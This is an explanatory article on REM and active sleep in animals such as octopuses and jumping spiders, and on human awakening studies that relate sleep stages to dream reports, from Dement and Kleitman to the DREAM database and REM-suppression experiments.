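# Active Sleep, REM Sleep and Whether Animals Dream

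## Sleep stages and what counts as a dream

Sleeping mammals and birds alternate between a still stage and a stage in which the body twitches, the eyes usually dart about, and the brain's electrical activity looks much as it does when the animal is awake. Researchers have found something similar in animals as distantly related to mammals as spiders and cephalopods.

*Octopus laqueus*, a small nocturnal octopus from the tidal pools of Okinawa, sleeps by day in its den, lying flat with its eyes closed and its skin white. About once an hour, for roughly a minute, its eyes and body move, its breathing quickens, and its skin changes rapidly through a series of patterns. In *Wake-like skin patterning and neural activity during octopus sleep*, Pophale, Shimizu and colleagues (2023) matched several of these patterns to ones the same animals show when awake. The human sleep stage that most resembles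 this is REM sleep, named for its rapid eye movements, and people who wake from it can usually describe a dream. Whether the octopus also dreams depends on how closely its sleep resembles REM sleep and on whether dreaming accompanies the features they share.

### How to tell that an animal is asleep

Researchers identify sleep in mammals with the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp or the brain surface. This is not yet feasible for most invertebrates. Pophale's group did use probes in the octopus brain to record the local field potential (LFP), the electrical activity of the tissue around each electrode. But there was no agreed pattern of brain activity in sleeping octopuses to compare these recordings with, so the evidence for sleep had to come first from behaviour.

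Geiger, Capelle and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral evidence for two-stage sleep in spiders*, list the behavioural signs of sleep that researchers broadly agree on. The animal keeps still in a posture typical of its species. Posture matters because many waking animals also keep still. The jumping spiders in the study often stood in one place for long stretches of the day, but they kept turning and scanning their surroundings. At night they hung motionless under a sheet of silk, with the small feelers beside the mouth drawn in and the abdomen slowly sagging.

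A sleeping animal also has a higher arousal threshold, meaning that it takes a stronger stimulus to make it respond. To measure this in octopuses, Pophale's group used a solenoid (a small electrically driven plunger) to strike the tank wall at three strengths. The weakest tap made waking octopuses move but not sleeping ones, while the stronger taps got a reaction from both. The sleeping octopuses' reaction is also evidence that they were asleep, because sleep has to be quickly reversible. *A review of sleep deprivation studies evaluating the brain transcriptome* gives this as the feature that separates sleep from coma.

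Researchers added sleep rebound, the extra sleep that follows a loss of sleep, to the definition later and give it more weight than the other criteria. Stillness, a set posture, a regular resting place and a daily rhythm also occur in animals that are only resting, according to *The Birth of the Mammalian Sleep*, a review of these traits, whereas many researchers have taken rebound as an unequivocal sign of sleep. Testing for rebound requires keeping the animal awake. Pophale's group brushed their octopuses with a paintbrush every two or three minutes from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. on two consecutive days. Geiger's group released fruit flies into the spiders' enclosures for a night.

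Rebound can also be specific to one stage of sleep. When the octopus researchers interrupted a bout of skin patterning, the next bout came early, which suggests that the animal needs a certain amount of this state in particular. None of these tests provides evidence about what the animal feels, if it feels anything.

### The stages of human sleep

Scorers make the finer divisions of human sleep from three simultaneous recordings. The EEG records brain activity, the electrooculogram (EOG) records eye movements, and the electromyogram (EMG), often from the chin, records muscle tone. Scorers usually work in 30-second stretches and assign each one to waking, REM sleep or one of three stages of non-REM (NREM) sleep. The table gives the signs that the American Academy of Sleep Medicine uses, as summarised in *A dream EEG and mentation database* (2025), which introduces DREAM, a shared archive of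 sleep recordings and dream reports. Frequencies are in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

| Stage | EEG | Eye movements | Muscle tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking | Small, fast waves; an 8–12 Hz alpha rhythm during relaxation with closed eyes | Active | High |
| N1 (sleep onset) | Slows towards 4–7 Hz (theta) | Slow, rolling | Reduced |
| N2 (light sleep) | Sleep spindles (brief bursts at 12–16 Hz) and K-complexes (large single waves) | None | Lower still |
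| N3 (deep or slow-wave sleep) | Trains of large waves at 0.5–4 Hz (delta) | None | Minimal |
| REM sleep | Small waves of mixed frequency, much like waking | Rapid | Absent (atonia) |

The changes from waking to N3 run in one direction. REM sleep breaks this pattern because the EEG returns towards its waking form while the muscles go slack. The boundaries between stages are less sharp than they look in a table. When the DREAM researchers ran an automatic scorer on six of their datasets, it matched the human scoring a little over 72% of the time on average, close to the rate at which human scorers agree with one another.

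Much of REM sleep is visible without instruments. Blumberg, Lesku and colleagues (2020), in *What is REM sleep?*, describe an adult cat entering it. The cat's head and limbs go slack, its eyes dart beneath closed lids, its breathing becomes irregular, and its limbs and whiskers twitch vigorously. The twitches are brief jerks of otherwise limp muscles and come in bouts separated by quieter intervals. Instruments also show that the body suspends its internal heat production and that the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, produces a steady theta rhythm.

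The theta rhythm complicates the usual description of the REM sleep EEG as "wake-like". Pagel (2024), in *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)*, argues that the human EEG looks wake-like only because theta barely reaches electrodes on the scalp. Electrodes inside the skulls of patients undergoing surgery for epilepsy picked it up clearly. Pagel therefore treats theta as the defining sign of REM sleep and the likeness to waking as an artefact. Blumberg and colleagues count both theta and an activated cortex among the components of REM sleep, so the disagreement is partly over which component should define it. This matters for other animals because "wake-like brain activity" is often the first thing researchers look for in them.

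### How REM sleep got its names

Nobody identified REM sleep in adults until the early 1950s, although the eye movements are visible through a sleeping child's eyelids. Most scientists assumed that the brain switched off at night, so they considered an all-night EEG a waste of expensive paper. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Stubborn Scientist Who Unraveled A Mystery of the Night*, the discovery began when Eugene Aserinsky, a graduate student at the University of Chicago, was assigned to watch the eyelids of sleeping infants. His supervisor was Nathaniel Kleitman, the leading sleep researcher of the time. Aserinsky decided to track all the infants' eye movements, and he first noticed a period of about twenty minutes in which the eyes did not move at all, after which the baby usually woke.

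One night in December 1951, Aserinsky connected his eight-year-old son, Armond, to an old brain-wave machine. Some hours later, the pens recording the boy's eye movements and brain waves began to swing as though he were awake and looking around. Aserinsky went in and found him fast asleep. Suspecting a fault in the machine, he repeated the recording, and from the autumn of 1952 he ran more than fifty sessions on some two dozen people with better equipment. When he woke people during the eye movements, they tended to recall dreams with vivid visual imagery. He and Kleitman reported the eye movements and the dreams together in a two-page paper in *Science* in September 1953. William Dement, a medical student who had helped with the sessions, investigated the link further with Kleitman in studies between 1955 and 1957.

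Dement also found a similar state in cats. The French physiologist Michel Jouvet repeated that observation and found that the cats also lost muscle tone. The chapter *REM Sleep* explains that he called the state paradoxical sleep because the cat's EEG resembled that of waking while the cat remained asleep and unresponsive. Jouvet's 1967 review, *Neurophysiology of the States of Sleep*, contains long lists of synonyms for the two kinds of sleep, and a term meaning "deep sleep" appears in both lists. During the 1960s researchers settled on slack muscles, rapid eye movements and an activated cortex as the signs of REM sleep, based largely on studies of adult humans and a few other mammals.

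### Why researchers speak of active sleep

That standard fails for a newborn rat. The pup's eyelids stay sealed until about the fifteenth day after birth, and before about the eleventh day its EEG shows only long silences and short bursts, which don't distinguish sleep from waking. Yet by the second day the pup already alternates between making large, coordinated movements with firm muscles and a state researchers call active sleep, in which its limbs and whiskers twitch while its muscles are slack (atonia). The pup has no REM sleep by the adult standard, but a great deal if judged by twitching and atonia.

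Researchers also use "active sleep" for human newborns, and call their stiller, more regular sleep "quiet sleep". *Sleep as a driver of pre- and postnatal brain development* credits Maria Denisova and Nicholai Figurin with one of the first descriptions of the alternation between the two, in 1926, 25 years before the recording of Armond Aserinsky. Taken strictly, "REM sleep" would be an awkward term here too, because an infant can be in active sleep without any rapid eye movements, as *Sleep Disturbances in Newborns* notes.

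Researchers disagree about whether infant active sleep is an early form of adult REM sleep. *The Neural Substrates of Infant Sleep in Rats* describes both positions. One is that the two are continuous, since twitches occur together with slack muscles in both pups and adults. The other is that very early sleep is a mixture of components that only gradually separates into the adult stages. Blumberg and colleagues favour continuity. A good piece of evidence for their view is that when a REM-type EEG appears, at around day eleven, it immediately coincides with the twitching and slack muscles. They compare REM sleep to a rope whose strands appear one after another during development and join those already in place.

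The same difficulty arises in other animals, where it does not go away with age. In a jumping spider, the retina moves behind a fixed lens. Pophale and colleagues saw no coordinated arm movements, such as reaching, during the octopus's bouts of active sleep, which may indicate some muscle inhibition. They add that octopus and vertebrate bodies lack the corresponding parts needed for a proper comparison with atonia. The term "active sleep" avoids claiming more than observers have seen.

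The term "active sleep" is also ambiguous. Blumberg and colleagues note that "active" can refer to muscle twitches or to brain activation, and an animal may show one without the other. In jumping spiders, active sleep means bouts of movement, because the evidence so far is behavioural. In the octopus, it means movement together with wake-like brain activity. "REM-like" is a looser label for any state that shares some signs of REM sleep, whatever its origin or function. The shared signs may be homologous, meaning inherited from a common ancestor, or convergent, meaning they evolved separately. The octopus and vertebrate lineages split roughly 550 million years ago, and Pophale and colleagues think convergence is the more likely explanation.

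### Two senses of "dream"

An observer can identify a sleeper's stage of sleep from the outside, but evidence of dreams comes almost entirely from what people report on waking. How many dreams a study finds also depends on how it defines a dream. In the narrow sense, which is roughly the everyday meaning, a dream is an immersive, story-like experience of being in a world. In the broad sense, a dream is any experience during sleep, even a single image or a passing thought.

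The DREAM researchers use the broad sense but require that the sleeper recall the experience. They sort reports into three classes. In the first, the person remembers some specific content. In the second, which sleep researchers call a white dream, the person is sure of having experienced something but cannot recall any of it. In the third, the person has no impression of any experience. These reports are ambiguous, because someone who experienced nothing and someone who has forgotten everything will give the same answer.

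Suppose a woman wakes from N2 and says she had been wondering whether she locked the back door, with no scene or sequence of events. This counts as a dream in NREM sleep on the broad definition but not on the narrow one. Over many awakenings, the choice of definition can change how much dreaming is attributed to a sleep stage. Pagel reports that early studies put dreaming outside REM sleep at about 7%, while later figures exceed 70%. He attributes the rise to both better methods and a wider definition.

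The definition of dreaming in animals cannot depend on recall, since nobody can wake an octopus and ask what it experienced. That leaves dream-like experience, meaning any felt experience during sleep, however simple. Processing alone does not count, because a brain can process a great deal without the animal being aware of any of it. A momentary impression of something pale and moving would be enough. Showing that an octopus dreams in the narrow sense, in which it finds itself in a den or on a reef with events unfolding around it, would require much more evidence.

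### The two links

The usual argument that animals dream is an analogy with people. In Knowable Magazine's *Do spiders dream?*, Daniela Rößler, a behavioural ecologist at the University of Konstanz who had filmed REM-like bouts in jumping spiders, says dreaming is a distinct possibility if the spiders are asleep and if what looks like REM sleep really is REM sleep. Geiger and colleagues, including Rößler, have since used the behavioural tests to show that another species of jumping spider does sleep.

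The rest of the argument needs two links. The first connects REM sleep to dreaming in humans, and it requires REM sleep, or something that happens in it, to be a reliable sign that the sleeper is having an experience. The second connects the animal's active sleep to human REM sleep, and it requires more than a similar appearance.

REM sleep has several components, and for the two links to connect, the animal must share whichever of them goes with dreaming in people. If that turned out to be a pattern of activity in the cortex, a twitching leg would be weak evidence on its own. "Dream" must also keep the same meaning throughout, because evidence that REM sleep brings some kind of experience would not show that an animal in a similar state experiences a story. Only the link between REM sleep and dreaming in humans can be tested by waking sleepers at different points in the night and asking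 what was going through their minds.

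## What people report when woken from each stage of sleep

In 1937, Loomis, Harvey and Hobart published one of the first classifications of sleep stages. In the same paper, they described a sleeper who woke at the twist of a doorknob and reported that "someone had made a noise like a train." In *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, a review of such awakenings, Stucky (2025) notes that the sleeper had been in what researchers now call N3, so this may be the first confirmed report of an experience from NREM sleep. Loomis and his colleagues, however, attributed the dream to the minute of lighter sleep between the noise and the report.

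In every awakening study since, the recording has shown which stage the sleeper was woken from, but researchers have still had to decide whether the memory the sleeper reports comes from that stage.

### How an awakening study works

The basic procedure has changed little since the 1950s. A volunteer sleeps wearing sleep-recording electrodes while an experimenter watches the recording in the next room. Once the chosen stage has settled in, the experimenter sounds a buzzer or calls the volunteer's name, and immediately asks a fixed question about what was happening just before. The volunteer answers, usually into a recorder, and goes back to sleep until the next awakening. Scorers later assign a stage to the last half-minute or so of sleep before each awakening, and judges sort the reports into classes.

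The researchers use this to calculate a recall rate, the percentage of awakenings from a given stage that yield a report. The rate doesn't count experiences the sleeper has forgotten. The studies also tend to be small. The 69 studies since 2000 that Stucky collected had an average of 27 participants, with between three and four awakenings each.

### Dement and Kleitman's result

In Aserinsky and Kleitman's first tests, sleepers reported a detailed dream after 20 of 27 awakenings during rapid eye movements, compared with 2 of 23 while the eyes were still. Dement and Kleitman repeated the comparison on a larger scale in 1957. According to Simply Psychology's *Dement and Kleitman (1957)*, nine adults avoided coffee and alcohol for the day, then went to bed in a quiet, dark room. A doorbell near the bed woke them at various points in the night. The experimenters did not tell them which stage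 they had been in. Each sleeper said whether they had been dreaming and, if so, described the dream into a recording device.

The sleepers reported a dream after 152 of 191 awakenings from REM sleep (80%) and after 11 of 160 from NREM sleep (7%). The experimenters also woke sleepers with a bell either 5 or 15 minutes into a REM period and asked them which it had been. Sleepers answered correctly in 45 of 51 five-minute trials and 47 of 60 fifteen-minute trials. Dream reports contained more words when the REM period had been longer.

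Dement and Kleitman suspected that even the 11 NREM dreams were left over from REM sleep. According to the student notes in Knowt's *Relation of Eye Movements During Sleep to Dream Activity*, sleepers recalled a dream in 5 of 17 awakenings within eight minutes of the end of a REM period, but in only 6 of 132 later ones. One would expect this pattern if a dream from REM sleep stays in memory for a few minutes and then fades.

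The 7% figure is less solid than it looks. Montangero (2018), in *Dreaming and REM sleep, history and current conceptions*, points out that sleepers described mental content after more than 7% of the NREM awakenings, but Dement and Kleitman left out descriptions they considered incoherent or too thin. The figure therefore counts dreams in something like the narrow sense. Five of the nine people supplied almost all the data, and the only confirmation came from the laboratory that had proposed the idea. The idea still quickly became the standard view, and in 1960 Dement titled a paper on the loss of REM sleep "The effect of dream deprivation".

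### Foulkes changes the question

Other laboratories soon got different numbers. In 1959 Goodenough and colleagues obtained dreams from 34% of NREM awakenings, and from 53% among people who said they often remembered their dreams. They still accepted the standard view and explained the extra reports as memories of earlier REM dreams.

The psychologist David Foulkes also accepted it when he began the study he published in 1962. He wanted to find when dreaming starts as a REM period approaches. He woke people in REM sleep and in the N2 or N3 sleep just before it, expecting the earlier awakenings to yield little. People reported a dream after at least half of them, so he woke people earlier still, but never found a point at which the reports stopped. He concluded that dreaming might be more or less continuous through the night.

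Foulkes also asked sleepers "What was going through your mind?" instead of "What were you dreaming?", which invited them to mention thoughts and images they might not have called dreams. He woke sleepers about 200 times, and about 70% of the awakenings from NREM sleep produced a report with some content. After he excluded roughly a quarter of these reports because a judge might consider them mere thinking, the rate of dreams was still 54%. Rechtschaffen, a sleep physiologist, repeated the work with Foulkes in 1964 and confirmed that NREM dreams were far more frequent than the standard view allowed.

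Some of the NREM dreams came from the first cycle of the night, before the sleeper had entered REM sleep, so they cannot have been left over from an earlier REM period. Montangero also cites J. Allan Hobson, a psychiatrist who for decades explained dreaming by the physiology of REM sleep. Hobson observed that recall drops to the usual NREM rate less than five minutes after a REM period ends. Leftover memories could explain a few reports in those minutes, but not reports from half of all NREM awakenings.

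The famous change of question may matter less than people assume. Stucky compared modern studies that asked about dreams with studies that asked what was going through the sleeper's mind, and found that recall rates hardly differed. Because these were separate studies, and only about a fifth of them used the word "dream", the comparison could have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that the early gap came more from what Dement and Kleitman counted as a dream than from how they worded the question.

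### Nielsen and covert REM sleep

In 2000, Tore Nielsen, a Canadian dream researcher, reviewed 35 awakening studies. Recall averaged 81.9% for REM sleep and 43% for NREM sleep. The REM figure had stayed steady since the 1950s, while the NREM figure had risen to about 60% by the 1990s. Montangero considers the 43% misleading because 21 of the 35 studies date from before 1970, including the original studies, whose very low NREM rates nobody has reproduced. Recall averaged 83% for REM sleep and 60% for NREM sleep in Stucky's later set of 69 studies, so the NREM figure seems to have levelled off.

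Dream reports from NREM stages such as N2 could mean that dreaming does not depend on REM sleep. Nielsen proposed instead that they come from covert REM sleep, in which some REM processes switch on during NREM sleep without producing enough of the standard signs for a scorer to notice. He expected these episodes mainly around the borders of REM periods and at sleep onset. The EEG gives some support for episodes at sleep onset, because just after the waking alpha rhythm disappears it looks more like REM sleep than like N2.

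Replying to commentators in *Covert REM sleep effects on REM mentation*, Nielsen (2000) described the support for the covert REM sleep model as largely circumstantial and acknowledged that many researchers were unconvinced. There is good reason for doubt, because if every dream outside REM sleep counts as evidence of hidden REM sleep, no awakening could weaken the link between REM sleep and dreaming. Domhoff (2005), reviewing the dispute over where dreams come from, quotes Hobson's most extreme version of the idea: "all of sleep is REM sleep (more or less)."

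Covert REM sleep would also make dreaming harder to study in animals, because if the processes responsible for dreaming can run without slack muscles or darting eyes, an observer could not use those signs to tell when the processes were running in an animal's brain.

### The DREAM database

Nielsen and Stucky averaged percentages from studies that used different procedures and definitions of dreaming. The DREAM archive instead contains data from individual awakenings. Wong and colleagues describe its first release in *A dream EEG and mentation database*. It has 20 datasets, covering 505 participants and 2,643 awakenings. Each awakening has a brain recording of at least 20 seconds immediately before waking and a report sorted into a standard category.

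For 1,550 of the awakenings the researchers compared the last stage of sleep with the class of report, counting dreams in the broad sense.

| Stage before waking | Awakenings | Experience with content | Experience, content forgotten | No experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 110 | 97 (88%) | 1 (1%) | 12 (11%) |
| N2 | 861 | 485 (56%) | 68 (8%) | 308 (36%) |
| N3 | 64 | 31 (48%) | 7 (11%) | 26 (41%) |
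| REM | 515 | 416 (81%) | 12 (2%) | 87 (17%) |

People were slightly more likely to report an experience when woken from N1, the few minutes of drifting off, than from REM sleep. In REM sleep, 416 awakenings yielded an experience with content and 87 yielded no experience, a ratio of about 4.8 to 1. In N2 the counts were 485 and 308, or about 1.6 to 1. The odds were therefore about three times as high in REM sleep as in N2. The shares of awakenings that yielded an experience with content differed less, at 81% in REM sleep and 56% in N2. After Wong's group adjusted for differences between studies and between people, N1 still ranked highest, followed by REM sleep and then N2.

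The N3 row is based on only 64 awakenings. Even if each is treated as an independent trial, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 61%, a range that includes the rate for N2. Wong and colleagues conclude that reports become rarer as NREM sleep deepens. Stucky found no significant difference between N2 and N3 in the 69 studies, with averages of 53% and 51%. Both analyses show a large drop after N1, and any further drop from N2 to N3 is probably small.

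The recall rates also allow a rough estimate of how much experience occurs in each stage. A fairly typical eight-hour night has 5% N1, 55% N2, 20% N3 and 20% REM sleep, or 24, 264, 96 and 96 minutes. If a random awakening samples the sleeper's experience fairly, multiplying each stage's minutes by its recall rate gives 21 minutes of experience in N1, 148 in N2, 46 in N3 and 78 in REM sleep. Of these 293 minutes, 215, or a little over 70%, fall outside REM sleep. If REM sleep takes up 25% of the night and N2 50%, the share outside REM sleep is about two thirds.

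That result depends heavily on the broad definition. Dement and Kleitman's stricter counts were 80% for REM sleep and 7% for all other sleep. At those rates, the same eight hours would include about 77 minutes of dreaming in REM sleep and 27 minutes outside it, so only about a quarter of dreaming would fall outside REM sleep.

### Can the EEG show who was dreaming?

Wong's group also tested whether the EEG just before waking differed between people who then reported an experience and people who reported none. Using recordings from three electrodes in six of the datasets, they trained a program to tell the two groups apart from features such as the strength of slow and fast waves. They measured its success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program correctly ranks a pair of recordings, one from each group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

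The best average score was 0.700 in REM sleep and 0.586 in NREM sleep. Both are better than chance, but the NREM program would put about four pairs in ten in the wrong order. Paris Brain Institute's *An International Database to Better Understand Dreams* (2025) lists decoding brain waves to predict whether someone is dreaming among the field's recent breakthroughs. The DREAM scores support only a modest version of that claim. Stucky also describes a "dream catcher" experiment in which one team collected the data and another analysed it without knowing the answers. The analysts could not predict dreams from the EEG better than chance.

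A second analysis used an automatic scorer that gives each stretch of sleep a probability of being waking, NREM or REM sleep, whereas a human scorer picks a single label. The scorer gave NREM stretches a higher probability of being waking when they ended in a report of experience than when they did not. Wong and colleagues suggest that NREM dreams may reflect "covert wake", a counterpart to Nielsen's covert REM sleep. If so, people have experiences in NREM sleep when the brain is a little closer to being awake.

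Alternatively, a brain closer to waking may be better at remembering an experience long enough to report it. Awakening studies cannot easily separate having an experience from remembering it, because researchers learn of the experience only through the sleeper's memory.

### How REM and NREM reports differ

People woken from REM sleep give longer reports, on average, than people woken from NREM sleep. Researchers have also described REM reports as more vivid, emotional, bizarre and story-like, and NREM reports as closer to ordinary thinking. According to Pagel, there is contrary evidence for all of these differences except length.

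Much of that evidence comes from matching reports for length. When John Antrobus compared REM and NREM reports of similar word count in 1983, the differences in content were no longer significant. Foulkes and Schmidt reached the same conclusion that year by another method. Casagrande and colleagues found in 1996 that matching removed most differences, but REM reports were still more bizarre and differed in visual imagery. Matching is fair if REM reports are longer only because people remember REM dreams better. If they are longer because more happens in REM dreams, matching removes part of the difference the researchers were looking for.

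Reports from all stages grow longer, more emotional and more story-like towards morning. N3 is concentrated in the first hours of sleep and REM sleep in the last, so comparing reports from the two partly compares early night with late night. Cicogna and colleagues avoided this problem in 1998 by collecting the last dream before people woke naturally in the morning. About half of these dreams came from N2 and a quarter from REM sleep, and the researchers found no difference in length or quality between the two.

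People woken from N1, when they are just falling asleep, can report experiences as bizarre and vivid as those from REM sleep, though their reports are shorter. Domhoff (2010) uses this dreamlike thinking to argue that dreaming is what an activated brain does by default once a person loses awareness of the outside world and of their own situation.

Some NREM reports therefore count as dreams even in the narrow sense, although estimates of how many vary a good deal. In a 2005 review, Domhoff gives laboratory evidence that at least 10% of NREM reports resemble REM reports, and that many N2 reports from late in the night are indistinguishable from them. In another 2005 paper, Domhoff suggests a useful test. A dream gives the sleeper a sense of taking part in an event, with characters, activities and social contact, while other mental activity during sleep is more fleeting or fragmentary. By this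 test, the woman in N2 who wondered about her back door would have been dreaming only if she had, for example, had a sense of walking up to it with her sister to check the lock.

### Forgetting and white dreams

In the early Chicago studies, people woken from REM sleep reported no dream between a fifth and a quarter of the time. Kleitman and his colleagues assumed that these sleepers had dreamed and forgotten it, but that people who reported no dream when woken from NREM sleep had not dreamed. Montangero calls this inconsistent, and the criticism seems fair, since the evidence was the same in both cases.

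Forgetting accounts for some of the missing reports. A dream lasts only a few minutes in short-term memory unless the person attends to it on waking, and a bright light or a thought about the day ahead can be enough to make them forget it. In Stucky's comparison, waking people by calling their name instead of using an alarm increased recall by about 20 percentage points, but only in NREM sleep. The method of waking cannot change what someone has already experienced, so unless hearing their name encourages people to invent experiences, the extra reports must describe ones that an alarm would have made them forget.

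Recall was also about 14 points higher at home than in the laboratory, although only a few of the studies took place at home. In the DREAM data, NREM recall varied between people by more than chance, age, sex and study design could explain, but REM recall did not. Two groups of five people woken from N2 may therefore have very different recall rates.

Forgetting probably does not explain every failure to report a dream. The neuroscientists Nir and Tononi point out that neurological patients who say they have stopped dreaming are no more likely to have memory disorders than patients who still dream. If poor memory were the main reason for a lack of reports, the two problems should occur together more often.

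In the DREAM table, white dreams followed 8% of awakenings from N2 and 11% from N3, but only 2% from REM sleep. They were more common in Stucky's studies, averaging 24% in NREM sleep and 7% in REM sleep. The usual interpretation is that the sleeper dreamed but forgot the content. If so, counting only reports with content understates how often people have experiences during sleep, especially NREM sleep. Including white dreams raises the DREAM figure for N2 from 56% to 64% and for REM sleep from 81% to 83%.

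Stucky also suggests that some NREM experiences may be faint, with little content or sense of self, which would leave little to remember. A white dream might then be a fairly accurate report of an experience with very little in it. In an animal, such an experience would still count as dream-like, though nobody could detect it by looking for signs of a story.

### Children and REM sleep

If REM sleep reliably produced dreams, young children should dream more than anyone, because they spend more of their time in it. Montangero recalls that some professors used to tell students that infants dream for 15 hours a day, because they spend about that long in a sleep resembling REM sleep. Foulkes tested the idea on older children by waking them in a sleep laboratory and following them as they grew up.

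Children under about seven reported a dream after only about a fifth of their awakenings from REM sleep, compared with roughly four fifths for adults. The dreams they reported were short and static, often a single image of an animal, and the child seldom took part in them. Dreams in which the child moved around and did things became common only later in childhood. Children who were better at picturing and rearranging objects in their minds tended to recall the most dreams. Foulkes concluded that dreaming is a mental skill that develops as children learn to imagine scenes.

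Critics think Foulkes may have measured children's ability to report dreams rather than how often they dream. A four-year-old woken in a strange room and questioned by an adult may say "nothing" because the child is shy, sleepy or lacks the words. If adults recall less in the laboratory than at home, the difference may well be larger for small children. When parents collected dreams at home for researchers, young children told longer stories in which they themselves appeared, but parents can prompt children, and children can make up stories to please them. Foulkes's best reply is that recall was linked to visual-spatial skills. If language were the problem, recall should have followed verbal ability more closely. But picturing a scene may also help a child remember it, so the link does not settle whether the younger children had fewer dreams or remembered fewer.

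The safest conclusion is that spending a long time in REM sleep is not evidence of a rich dream life, in a child or in any other animal. If Foulkes is right, REM sleep alone is not enough for dreams in the narrow sense, because the sleeper must also be able to construct a scene mentally. His findings do not rule out simpler experiences that a small child cannot describe.

### Do dreams happen during sleep at all?

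All of this evidence assumes that a report on waking describes something that happened earlier. The French logician Goblot denied this in 1896. He argued that people produce dreams while they are waking up, which he considered a gradual process.

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm raised a different doubt in his book *Dreaming* (1959). He argued that someone who is sound asleep cannot judge that they are asleep or that anything is happening to them. Dreamers therefore cannot confirm that they are dreaming, and the only basis for saying that a person dreamed is what they tell others afterwards. Most readers took Malcolm to be denying that dreams are experiences at all, though he did not claim that a dream is the same thing as the report. In 1976 Daniel Dennett developed the problem into a rival theory, in which the brain composes stories during sleep without any consciousness and loads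 one into memory at the moment of waking, like a cassette into a player. The person would wake with exactly the memories that a conscious dream would have left. Dennett did not insist that this happens, but he argued that reports alone cannot rule it out.

Montangero collects several findings against Goblot's version. Sounds and other stimuli presented 30 seconds to three minutes before waking can appear in a dream. REM reports are longer than N2 reports, although the sleepers do not know which stage they were in. REM reports get longer with time spent in REM sleep, up to about 45 minutes. Montangero also argues that abrupt awakenings yield richer dreams than gradual ones, although a gradual awakening should give Goblot's process more time. This last point is weaker, because the studies in Stucky's review that described their awakenings as gentle had higher recall.

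Dennett's version is harder to refute this way, because an unconscious process could also work a sound into the story and produce more material in a longer REM period. To make his version less plausible, researchers need evidence of the experience from the sleeper during sleep.

Lucid dreamers know that they are dreaming and can sometimes control what happens, and some can signal to an experimenter while still asleep. The volunteer and the experimenter agree beforehand on a signal, such as looking all the way left and right several times. REM sleep slackens most of the body's muscles but not those that move the eyes. When the volunteer realises that they are dreaming, they make the agreed movements, and electrodes beside the eyes pick them up while the rest of the recording still shows REM sleep. After waking, the volunteer describes giving the signal, and the experimenter can check the description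 against the recording. Some dreamers have signalled with facial movements, changes in breathing or clenched fists instead. In a 2021 study by Konkoly and colleagues, some lucid dreamers answered simple arithmetic questions with eye movements.

These signals contradict Malcolm, since the sleepers correctly judged that they were asleep and acted on that judgement. Dennett's theory could still be right only if the brain unconsciously remembered the agreement, picked the right moment and gave the signal, then created a false memory of having done so on purpose. That is possible, but with this assumption the theory has no advantage over the ordinary view that the person was dreaming.

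Lucid dreams are rare, however, and lucid dreamers may be closer to waking than other sleepers. Their signals show that experience can occur during REM sleep, but they don't confirm the rates in the DREAM table, which are 81% of awakenings from REM and 56% from N2. The evidence for ordinary dreams is still people's reports and the many ways those reports vary with what happened during sleep. The signalling method also can't be used with animals such as octopuses, because the sleeper has to agree to it in words before going to bed.

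## Dreaming without REM sleep, and REM sleep without dreaming

In awakening studies, people report experiences from every stage of sleep, but these studies don't rule out Nielsen's idea that a hidden form of REM sleep produces the dreams outside REM sleep. Other evidence comes from people who have lost REM sleep or dreaming, but not both, because of brain damage or a drug. If the mechanisms of REM sleep produce dreams, the two should disappear together.

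### Patients who stopped dreaming

In the 1990s the neuropsychologist Mark Solms asked neurological patients whether their dreams had changed since their illness or injury. Some said they no longer dreamed, and their damage tended to be in one of two places. One was the region towards the back of the brain where the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes meet, which helps combine the senses into a picture of the surrounding space. The other was the white matter (the fibres that connect brain areas) deep in the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes. Surgeons cut much the same fibres in the lobotomies of the mid-twentieth century, and many of their patients also stopped dreaming.

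The damage had usually spared the pons, the part of the brainstem that generates REM sleep. When researchers recorded the sleep of patients like these, they still found REM sleep. In 2004, Bischof and Bassetti described a woman who stopped dreaming after a stroke on both sides of the back of her brain. She still had REM sleep, but she reported no dreams even when the researchers woke her from it.

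Few of the other cases are as well documented. Most of the patients told a doctor that they had stopped dreaming, and nobody woke them during REM sleep to check. Strokes and tumours also destroy large and irregular areas, so it is hard to tell which part of the damage stopped the dreaming.

The patients may also still dream but not remember it. Perrine Ruby, a dream researcher in Lyon, favours an explanation of this kind. In *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, Ruby (2020) points out that the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes is involved in remembering personal events. It is also more active, in sleep and waking, in healthy people who often recall their dreams than in those who seldom do. Nir and Tononi observed that patients who report no dreams have no more memory disorders than other patients. This counts against a general loss of memory, but not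 against a problem confined to dreams.

### People with little or no REM sleep

Evidence from patients is thinner for the opposite case, dreaming without REM sleep. Brainstem damage large enough to abolish REM sleep often leaves a patient unconscious or barely able to communicate, and doctors seldom recorded whether the others still dreamed. Mutz and Javadi (2017), in *Exploring the neural correlates of dream phenomenology and altered states of consciousness*, therefore put it too strongly when they write that brainstem damage can abolish REM sleep while people continue to report dreams.

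The best-known survivor is a man called Y.C. in the medical literature. In 1984 Lavie and colleagues reported that he had damage to the pons and almost no REM sleep, yet led a normal life. About thirty years later, researchers recorded his sleep for four more nights and gave him formal cognitive tests. He still had very little REM sleep, and his scores were normal. Y.C. is better evidence about whether people need REM sleep than about what produces dreams, because normal cognitive scores don't show whether he dreams.

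Many antidepressants suppress REM sleep in healthy people, which allows a more controlled test. Oudiette and colleagues (2012), in *Dreaming without REM sleep*, gave eleven young men 50 milligrams of the antidepressant clomipramine and a placebo on different evenings. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew which was which. The experimenters woke the men every hour and asked what had been going through their minds.

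Clomipramine cut the men's REM sleep by 81% on average, but they still reported long, complex and bizarre dreams, with little change in any of these qualities or in pleasantness. Oudiette and colleagues concluded that the sleeping brain generates mental activity independently of sleep stage.

The conclusion goes a little further than the result supports. The reduction ranged from 39% in one man to 98% in another, so some still had a good deal of REM sleep, and a comparison of eleven people could miss a modest change in their dreams. Supporters of covert REM sleep could also argue that the drug removed the signs that scorers look for but left the underlying process running. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that NREM dreams are memories left over from REM periods, because REM sleep fell by four fifths without the dreams becoming noticeably poorer.

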